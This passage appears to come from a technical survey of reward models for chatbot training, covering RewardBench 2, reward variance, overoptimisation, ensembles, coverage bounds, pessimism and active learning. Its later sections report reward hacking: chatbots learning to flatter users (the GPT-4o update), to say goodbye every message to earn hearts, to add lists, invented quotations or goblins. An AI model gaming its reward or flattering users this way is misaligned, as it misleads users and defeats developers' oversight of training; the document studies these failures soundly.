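The last model lost its lead and fell behind the version trained on less data. This suggests the model had learned something specific to the test's format. But the test has only 154 questions, so its 13.6-point drop amounts to 21 questions, compared with 7 to 9 for the other models. The model could also have learned the format from training prompts that resembled the test without containing it. The critique does not conclude that Skywork trained on test data. It recommends benchmarks with secret items and leaderboards that mark which developers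 have published their training data.

### What RewardBench 2 changed

Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts for RewardBench 2 from unreleased conversations between users and chatbots. They checked that none of the prompts overlapped with 20 common tests of language models. In five of the six sections, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest. Guessing gives 25%, compared with 50% when there are only two answers. The table shows scores for Skywork's 8B model and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge.

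| Section | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected answers | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | false statements | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | they break a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | wrong results | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | they comply with a request they should refuse | 96.7 | 88.1 |
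| Focus | 495 | they are off topic or answer a different question | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | incorrect, where several other answers are equally right | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 1,865 | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The ties section has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A model that scores "red" far above "green" would train a chatbot to give the same answer every time, a fault that pairwise accuracy can't detect.

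Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Part of that drop comes from the format, because RewardBench 2 requires a model to rank the right answer above three wrong answers instead of one. If a model ranks the right answer above any one wrong answer 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it ranks the right answer above all three only about 73% of the time (0.9³). When Lai and colleagues split the RewardBench 2 items into pairs, a judge called RRM-32B scored 88.5. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports a score of 70.1 for the same judge on the original format.

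Reward models can still score higher on the benchmark. In June 2026, a year after its release, Skywork's 84.1 was still the highest score among the existing reward models in *Skill-RM*'s comparison. In August, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page listed results for 188 models and marked the benchmark as not saturated.

Malik and colleagues also trained reward models without tuning them for either the original RewardBench or the newer benchmark. Scores on the two benchmarks agreed more closely for these models than for other developers' models. This suggests that the other developers had optimised for the original RewardBench, which made it less informative about their models.

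How well benchmarks agree also depends on which models are compared. For 17 of the team's reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and agreement with Arena voters was 0.89. Without the three worst models, which scored between 6 and 41 on RewardBench 2, it was about 0.46. The two measures agree on which models are bad, but much less on which of the good ones is best.

### From test scores to trained chatbots

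The team used the same 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Each run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 chat model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. The table also gives results for picking the best of 16 answers, measured on a different set of tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
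|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three poor ones built on Tulu, with matching prompts | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork's data | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The nine reward models in the first row spanned almost 19 points on the benchmark, with no visible effect on the chatbots trained with them. The best chatbot, which scored 60.7, was trained with the reward model that had the second-lowest benchmark score.

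The reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and best-of-16 results, but they barely improved the chatbot. Llama Instruct and Tulu come from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. The two reward models trained only on Skywork's data also did worse than the first nine. They had the right base model, but their training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning.

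One possible reason is that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. Malik and colleagues found this tendency when reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. But a mismatch between base models doesn't always ruin training. Skywork's 8B reward model, built on Llama, clearly improved a Qwen chatbot. The Ai2 experiment included only five mismatched models, so we can't tell how general the problem is.

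### Accurate scores that barely vary

An accurate reward model can also teach very slowly. Suppose a policy gives an excellent, a good and a mediocre answer equally often, and almost never writes nonsense. Two reward models score these answers as follows:

| Answer | Share of the policy's answers | True quality | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | one third | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
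| Good | one third | 0.5 | 0.98 | −0.2 |
| Mediocre | one third | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.0 |
| Nonsense | almost none | −1.0 | −1.00 | −1.0 |

Model A ranks all six pairs correctly. Model B puts the mediocre answer above the good one, so its accuracy is 83%. In a simple policy with a separate weight for each answer, reinforcement learning changes each weight in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average. For the excellent answer, that difference is 1.00 − 0.98 = 0.02 with model A and 1.0 − 0.27 = 0.73 with model B. The excellent answer's weight therefore rises 37 times as fast at first with model B, and true quality rises 25 times as fast.

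Most of model A's score range separates sensible answers from nonsense, which the policy doesn't write. Stretching model A's scores to a wider range would help little if model B's scores had the same range. Rescaling the scores within each prompt, using only the policy's own answers, would remove the difference between the models here, but with a real reward model it would also magnify small errors in the scores.

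*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. The proof uses the variance of a reward model's scores over the starting policy's answers. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order variance^(−1/3), however accurate the reward model is. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long.

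An experiment tested the idea on a 2.8B language model, with another reward model, ArmoRM, supplying the gold reward. Five proxies were trained on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, and the number of those pairs that came from the policy itself was varied. A sixth reward model was made by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. All the models' scores were then put on a common scale. The table shows three of the proxies, the compressed model and the gold reward.

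| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The gold reward rose much more slowly in training on the compressed model than in training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gains from proxy training levelled off earlier, and the gold reward could start to fall.

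After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The researchers deliberately included a perfectly accurate model with low variance, which pulls the second correlation down, so the negative figure doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of accuracy and variance predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

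High reward variance alone doesn't ensure that the gold reward improves. Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The lowest-scoring model had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but the gold reward didn't rise accordingly. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy, so no single ranking could have been right for all of them.

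A wrong score can even speed up learning. If a policy often gives passable answers and rarely gives excellent ones, an accurate reward can draw it towards the passable answers and leave it stuck there for a long time. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that scoring passable answers too low avoids this. They also developed accuracy measures that give more weight to mistakes likely to harm training. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

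### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues compared two judges that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Qwen3-14B is a general language model, while RRM-32B was trained specifically for judging. Their accuracies were within one point of each other on all three benchmarks. The researchers then used each judge to train a copy of the same 8B chatbot. Both copies earned steadily higher rewards, but the average score across tests of science, code, instruction following and conversation rose from 53.9 to 59.1 for the copy trained with Qwen3-14B and collapsed for the one trained with RRM-32B.

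To find out why, the researchers examined the reasons behind correct verdicts. In one example, a user's presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and happens to contain a bulleted list, while the other is cold and clinical. A judge that picks the sympathetic answer because of its list gets the item right. But it may also reward lists wherever they appear, and a chatbot trained with that judge can learn to add them.

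| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | The same, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, split into pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Arena votes | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The team then calculated how often each judge gave both a correct verdict and a sound reason. This share correlated with the trained chatbots' performance at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. But these correlations rest on only a handful of judges, and one collapsed chatbot can dominate them. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 also varied only from about 73% to 76%, a range too narrow to predict much. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons for these tests and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them, so the measure partly reflects agreement with Gemini.

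The measure doesn't explain every result either. Training Qwen3-14B to give correct verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that had unsound reasons rose to 46.9%. The chatbot trained with this judge still averaged 59.4, slightly more than with the original judge. With a judge rewarded for sound reasons as well as correct verdicts, the chatbot averaged 61.7. This comparison is better evidence that the reasons matter, because the two trained judges started from the same model and learned from the same pairs.

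### What benchmark scores do predict

Benchmarks are still useful for best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, which included mathematics, code and general knowledge. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. The benchmark's factuality section was the best single predictor, and its mathematics section was especially informative about mathematics and code.

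RewardBench 2 scores correlate with best-of-16 performance because best-of-N uses only the order of the reward model's scores. As Razin and colleagues note, a perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always optimal for best-of-N. The correlation holds even among the better models. It is still about 0.65 across the 14 that remain after excluding the three poor reward models from the reinforcement learning experiment.

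That 0.87 may be lower for today's policies. The researchers used a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger ones got so many right that the choice among 16 hardly mattered. General correctness is also easier to predict than individual taste. On tasks where users' preferences differ, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found rank correlations with best-of-N results of only 0.09 for two existing datasets and 0.26 for its own benchmark.

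For reinforcement learning, a benchmark score works best as a minimum requirement. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, none of the three poor reward models raised the chatbot's average score as high as the nine good ones did, and the worst lowered it from 54.1 to 38.0. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes reinforcement learning with reward models of 7B to 72B parameters, also reports that RewardBench is a useful guide overall but that a higher score doesn't always produce a better chatbot. Training with the 7B model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B model.

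Malik and colleagues therefore recommend that developers doing reinforcement learning apply the training recipe of the leaderboard's top reward model to their own base model and prompts, rather than download the reward model itself.

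## What happens when a policy is optimised against the gaps?

A benchmark weights every mistake equally, but optimisation favours mistakes that raise a response's score. Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly, except that it gives its top score to any response with an invented quotation, and the policy writes one such response in every 1,000. About 0.2% of random pairs would contain one, so the reward model's pairwise accuracy would be about 99.8%, or about six mistakes on a test of 2,985 pairs.

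Best-of-N returns an invented quotation whenever at least one of the N responses contains one, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.999^N. The last column of the table shows the effect on average quality if the quality of ordinary responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and responses with an invented quotation have quality −5.

| N | Chance that best-of-N returns an invented quotation | Average true quality |
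|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.7 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 1.9 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | −2.0 |

As a policy is optimised against a fixed reward model, the quality of its outputs rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues measured curves of this shape, and a single rare error in the reward model is enough to produce one.

Reinforcement learning can reach far rarer flaws than best-of-n sampling can. Even with a KL penalty at β = 0.05, a one-point lead in reward can multiply the odds of a flawed response by e^20, or about 485 million. A flaw that the starting policy writes once in 100 million responses would then appear in 83% of them. Best-of-1,000 sampling would return the same flaw for about one prompt in 100,000.

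Training reaches such a response in steps, because the original policy would almost never sample one. Suppose a reward model adds a point for each compliment to the user, and a policy writes ten paragraphs, each with a 10% chance of containing a compliment. A response with ten compliments then has a probability of one in ten billion, and the best of 1,000 responses will most often have five. Reinforcement learning favours responses with two compliments over those with one, so compliments become more common in the next batch of samples. Once their probability reaches 50% per paragraph, one response in 1,024 has all ten. At 90%, about a third do. Best-of-N always samples from the original policy, so earlier rounds don't make compliments more likely. But the steps depend on partial rewards. If only the full set of ten compliments earned a reward, training would probably never find it.

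### Reward models that agree until optimisation begins

Developers rarely know which flaws their reward model favours, but they can train several reward models on the same data and see where their scores differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, did this at Google with models that are small by today's standards. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and the sample of web text they were trained on. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models for each task and size.

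Two of the tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit summaries and the other of helpful answers from HH-RLHF. In the third, the reward models learned to predict whether a news summary was consistent with its article. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on unseen data. At the largest size they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries and 69.2% on helpfulness, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. A developer would have had little reason to choose one model over another from these scores.

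The reward models diverged when used to select responses. When one model chose the best of n responses, the other models scored that response lower than the first model did, and the difference was much larger for models with a different pretraining seed. On both preference tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different best-of-16 responses more than half the time. The divergence persisted in larger models and grew under reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

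Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more with one another, but their agreement was misleading because they overestimated the same responses. Pretraining had determined what the comparisons left unspecified, as it did for the reward models built on Llama and Gemma, although here only the seeds differed.

### What ensembles catch and what they miss

An ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, can protect against flaws that the models don't share. If each of five models overrates one response in 1,000, and these errors are independent, all five overrate the same response only once in 10^15. Taking the lowest of the five scores would then remove almost all of the problem. A flaw shared by all five models would remain, because it would affect the lowest score too.

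Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and tried combining their scores using the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. Training on comparisons allows a reward model to add an arbitrary constant to all its scores for a prompt, and a model that happened to add ten points would never supply the minimum, whatever it had learned about the answers. The researchers therefore added a small term to the training loss that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

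With the 3B models on Reddit summaries, the best-of-N summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining seed and 90% for one with five different pretraining seeds. The ranking was similar in reinforcement learning. With single reward models, judged quality often fell while the reward was still rising. The same happened in many runs with shared-seed ensembles, but only at the smallest size with ensembles that used different pretraining seeds.

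The judge in these comparisons was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. Judging with PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't seen that data, revealed more cases in which reinforcement learning made responses worse. A judge trained on the same data apparently misses some of the same flaws as the reward model being optimised, which makes the results look better than they are.

The researchers also looked for habits that the best ensembles had failed to prevent:

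- In the helpfulness data, about 8% of preferred answers and about 8% of rejected ones were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers were, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members.
- Labellers had slightly preferred longer summaries of Reddit posts and ones that copied more from the post. Training with the ensemble doubled both the length and the longest copied sequence.
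- Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid contradicting the article.

All the ensemble's members scored these changes as improvements, so their scores gave no warning. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles usually capture uncertainty well for cases near the boundary between good and bad in the training data. Far from that boundary, all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

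### Why an earlier study was more optimistic

Earlier in 2023, Coste, Anwar and colleagues had found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that ensembles practically eliminated overoptimisation. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7B reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Their proxies all started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some runs, they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

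"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compares an ensemble's mean score with two cautious alternatives, the lowest score and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, overoptimisation occurred only with the mean score, and only when labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over single reward models with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which limited how much the policy improved.

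The two studies probably disagree partly because they used different gold standards. If the 7B reward model gave higher scores to longer answers or more lists, a policy that produced them would count as better, and Coste and colleagues would have recorded no overoptimisation. They also flipped labels at random, which creates the kind of errors that combining models handles well. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons throughout and inspected the generated text, so they could find errors that every reward model had learned.

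Ensembles are therefore worth having if their members differ enough, but pretraining each member separately costs far more than only fine-tuning them separately. Using base models from different companies would be cheaper, but those models might not disagree about lists or flattery.

### Coverage as a number

Whether a reward model's errors matter depends on how far the optimised policy moves into responses that the data rarely included. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this with a coverage coefficient. For a prompt x, a starting policy π₀ and another policy π, it is

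C = average of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), over responses y drawn from π

C is 1 if the two policies are identical. If π writes only one kind of response, which makes up one in 1,000 of the starting policy's responses, and the relative probabilities within that kind are unchanged, C is 1,000. A high C means poor coverage. This definition assumes that the reward model was trained on comparisons between the starting policy's responses. If the comparisons came from elsewhere, the denominator should be the response's probability in that dataset rather than its probability under the starting policy.

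The coefficient connects average error in ordinary testing to error after optimisation. Write e(y) for the reward model's error on a response and ε² for the average of e(y)² over the starting policy's responses. Then:

1. The average of |e| under π equals the average of |e| · π/π₀ under π₀, since the ratio converts one policy's probabilities into the other's.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the average of (π/π₀)² under π₀, multiplied by ε.
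3. The average of (π/π₀)² under π₀ is the average of π/π₀ under π, which is C.

The error after optimisation is therefore at most √(C · ε²). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward model's only mistake is to give 1 instead of 0 to the one response in 1,000 that contains an invented quotation, ε² is 0.001. For a policy that writes only such responses, C is 1,000 and the limit is 1, which equals the actual error after optimisation.

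If ε² shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as in the theory with fixed features, a policy with a hundred times the coverage coefficient needs a hundred times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Collecting comparisons from the optimised policy could bring the coefficient back down to about 1.

Huang and colleagues proved that some loss is unavoidable. Any method that uses only samples from the starting policy and the reward model's scores will in some cases fall short of a policy with coefficient C by at least a quarter of √(C · ε²). More computation can't remove this loss, because the scores don't contain the missing information.

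Best-of-N can do worse than this limit. Selection makes any response at most N times as likely, so its coefficient is at most N and its error at most √(N · ε²). This part of the loss grows with N, while another part shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to include an excellent response. With the best N, the loss is of order (C · ε²)^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. Cutting ε to an eighth of its value therefore cuts the worst-case loss only to a quarter, while the best possible method would cut it to an eighth. A developer also has to find the best N, which can differ between prompts and depends on errors that nobody can observe.

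The problem is milder when no response needs to become more than a fixed number of times as likely as it was before optimisation. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N then comes close to the limit. This holds for tasks where every correct answer is equally good, such as mathematics problems marked only on the final result.

### Pessimism and its price

Pessimism means lowering a response's score where the evidence for it is thin. Coste and colleagues' lowest-of-five score is one version. Huang and colleagues propose another that needs only one reward model. Their method, inference-time pessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one that equals β · (C − 1)/2, so it charges the policy directly for poor coverage. The ideal policy then multiplies each response's original probability by

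max(0, (r − λ) / β)

where λ is the threshold that makes the probabilities add up to one. To sample from it, the algorithm draws N responses, calculates λ from their scores, then goes through responses in random order and accepts each with a probability proportional to this weight.

The weight grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially. Suppose ordinary responses score 0.5, and one response in 1,000 has a flaw and scores 1. With β = 0.05, the KL-penalised solution multiplies the odds of the flaw by e^10, so the flaw appears in 96% of responses. With the new penalty at the same β, λ is about 0.45 and the weight for the flaw is 11, so the flaw appears in only 1.1% of responses. For rewards between 0 and 1, no response can become more than 21 times as likely at this β.

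The same limit applies when the reward model is right. If the rare response that scores 1 is brilliant instead of flawed, the pessimistic policy will still return it only 1.1% of the time. A smaller β would raise that rate, but it would also raise the rate for flawed responses that score 1. Pessimism limits both equally, so telling them apart requires better evidence about rare responses.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with four reward models on questions with known answers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percent, when each reward model helps choose answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. GSM8K contains school mathematics, MATH contains harder problems, and the MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry.

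| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-8,192 | MMLU, pessimism | MATH, best-of-8,192 | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

Pessimism came out ahead in eight of the twelve comparisons and never trailed by more than a point, though many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also somewhat favours pessimism, because the researchers picked the best β in each case but kept N at 8,192. The benefit was clearest with the weakest reward model, where best-of-N made two of the three results worse than no selection. Pessimism mostly prevented such losses there and produced no large gains.

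### One unlucky comparison

Methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on comparisons, have the same weakness. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, proved that one comparison can distort the policy these methods train, even if the dataset covers the best response well. Their example has three responses, with rewards between 0 and 1. Most of the data concerns good responses such as A, while the bad response C appears in only one comparison, where it beats A by chance.

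DPO's loss keeps falling as C becomes more likely relative to A, so training raises C's probability as far as the policy's parameters allow. As in the earlier example with four answers, comparing the other responses more often wouldn't correct this. By the theorem, the chance of such a failure is at least 10% and the loss is more than 0.15. If C is rare enough that the dataset contains one comparison with it on average, the chance of exactly one is at least 37%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that is one point worse wins 27% of the time, so the chance that C appears exactly once and wins is at least about 9.9%, close to the theorem's 10%.

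Staying close to the starting policy doesn't prevent the failure. In the example, the starting policy gives all three responses the same probability, and no policy the parameters allow is more than about 0.12 nats away. Divergence penalties limit movement by the same rule everywhere, whether the data is plentiful or thin.

The opposite error can occur with rare good responses. If the starting policy already favours an excellent response that then loses its only comparison, training makes the policy worse. The researchers call overrating a bad response Type I reward hacking and underrating a good one Type II. Both proofs treat the responses as unrelated options. A language model can learn from thousands of other comparisons that C has a common fault, so a single label usually has much less influence in practice.

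Rashidinejad and Tian address the two problems separately. For the first, they add a term that raises the probability of the preferred responses in the dataset, which favours what the data covers well. For the second, they move each pair's label during training towards the preference that the policy currently implies, fast enough that rarely seen pairs barely change the policy. Their combined method, POWER-DL, also divides log-probabilities by response length, as does SimPO, an existing variant of DPO. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for policies based on Llama 3 8B.

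| Training pairs | Starting policy | DPO | DPO with the term for preferred responses | SimPO | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 existing pairs | 8.0 | 18.5 | 18.3 | 25.4 | 31.5 |
| HelpSteer2 prompts, policy's own responses | 33.4 | 40.9 | 39.9 | 43.2 | 47.2 |
| UltraFeedback, about 61,000 existing pairs | 4.8 | 22.5 | 19.1 | 24.4 | 27.0 |
| UltraFeedback prompts, policy's own responses | 33.4 | 44.2 | 46.0 | 43.2 | 49.0 |

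POWER-DL leads DPO by 13 points on the small dataset with responses from other models, and by 4.5 to 6.3 points in the other rows of the table. That fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that pessimism is the reason. Adding the pessimistic term to ordinary DPO helped in only one row, and SimPO gets more than half of the 13-point gain over DPO without one.

### Chatbots that exploited their rewards

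The same failures have occurred in large-scale training and in products with millions of users. If the reward model predicts ordinary labels badly, more comparisons of the same kind would help. If it predicts those labels well but misjudges the optimised policy's outputs, the developer needs different comparisons. If labellers rate the unwanted behaviour highly, even a reward model that predicted their labels perfectly would encourage it, so the developer has to change the objective.

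DeepSeek ran into this problem while training its reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 pairs. Another DeepSeek model had judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also kept the overall lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar. They still found that long training with this reward could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward. They used it only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps and relied on automatic checks for mathematics and code. Balancing the lengths removed length as a shortcut, but others evidently remained. This suggests that the data's coverage mattered more than its quantity, though a larger dataset might also have allowed more steps.

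*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained to predict whether a user of its Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. The training data was a million messages, 100,000 of which had received a heart. Across ten earlier chatbots that Meta hadn't trained to earn hearts, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave hearts. Meta then trained 70B chatbots on this reward together with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on live users.

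| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye in every message, for example to a user who kept typing gibberish. Both chatbots trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one.

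Too little data can't explain this, because users really did give more hearts, as the reward model had predicted. The main fault was in the objective, since a heart isn't the same as a useful answer. Poor coverage made the problem worse, because the data recorded reactions to single messages, not to two alternative replies at the same point in a conversation. It therefore couldn't show whether a farewell prompts people to give a heart or just tends to come when they give one. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. Their reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and the helpfulness reward would have to make up for that.

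OpenAI had a similar problem at a much larger scale in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

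The new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small live test liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the evaluations that decided the release measured flattery. Since the test users approved of the update, more ratings from people like them would have strengthened the case for releasing it. The fault was again in the objective, specifically in how much weight it gave to user ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and because the update changed several things at once, how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

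Other research supports the idea that optimisation amplifies flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study in which Sharma and colleagues optimised Claude 2 more strongly against a preference model and found that some kinds of flattery increased. In the paper's own experiment, reinforcement learning could make a model more agreeable when the written grading criteria expressed supportiveness as validation or deference. The experiment used these criteria instead of a reward model trained on comparisons, so a shortage of preference pairs could not have caused the effect.

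Flattery is also harder to detect than farewells. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes stock phrases of agreement from answers that argue for the user's view and omit the evidence against it. A word count can find only the phrases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief the user has revealed, and excludes mistakes the model would make anyway. A developer can measure it by asking the model the same questions with and without the user's opinion.

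Sometimes a policy exploits a feature unrelated to what people value. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward scored answers with either word higher than answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

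OpenAI wanted playful language and had no interest in goblins, so this looks like a gap in coverage, whether the reward came from comparisons or from written instructions. Comparing equally playful answers with and without creatures would have exposed the gap, but only if someone had thought to check for creatures. As goblins became more common under the Nerdy personality during training, they increased by almost the same proportion in responses without it, and OpenAI later found many of them in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. It also added an instruction to its coding tool to keep goblins out.

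## How can one get by with fewer comparisons, and tell when there are enough?

A few dozen comparisons of equally playful answers, with and without creatures, might have stopped OpenAI's goblins early, but someone would have had to think of making those comparisons. Useful comparisons are often hard to find, even though they are easy to label. Researchers have tried to find them by choosing pairs on which the reward model is uncertain, collecting fresh answers from the chatbot being trained, widening the range of prompts, and searching for answers that the reward model misjudges.

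### Which pairs carry the most information

In active learning, a developer uses the current model to choose which examples people label next. The standard criterion, described in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), is to pick the pair whose label is expected to give the most information about the model's parameters, which isn't always the pair with the most uncertain outcome.

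Suppose a developer has trained 100 versions of a reward model. For one pair of answers, all of them predict that 50% of people prefer answer A. For another pair, half the versions predict 90% and half predict 10%, so the average is also 50%. Labeling the first pair doesn't help tell which versions are right, because they all agree that people are evenly split, but a label on the second pair gives about 0.53 bits of information about which half is right.

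The two answers also have to differ for a label to be informative. If a reward model has a single feature with a true weight of 1, one label provides information about that weight equal to p(1 − p) times the squared difference in that feature between the two answers, where p is the chance that the better answer wins.

| Difference between the answers | Chance that the better one wins | Information from one label |
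|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |

A comparison provides no information if the two answers are identical, and little if they are so different that anyone could predict the result. The most informative pair is one whose better answer wins 92% of the time. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies the same kind of calculation, of how informative a pair is, to the last layer of a reward model. It recommends pairs that have moderate reward differences and together cover many kinds of answers. It also found that labelling is more efficient when annotators compare answers to different prompts.

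### A tenfold saving at Google DeepMind

The largest reported saving comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their reward model has 100 extra "heads", small networks that each turn its internal state into a score. Training works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. Each head predicts the chance of winning for both responses in every pair.
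3. The pair on which these predictions vary most goes to the labeller.
4. After 64 prompts, the algorithm updates the reward model, the heads and the policy, then starts again with the new policy.

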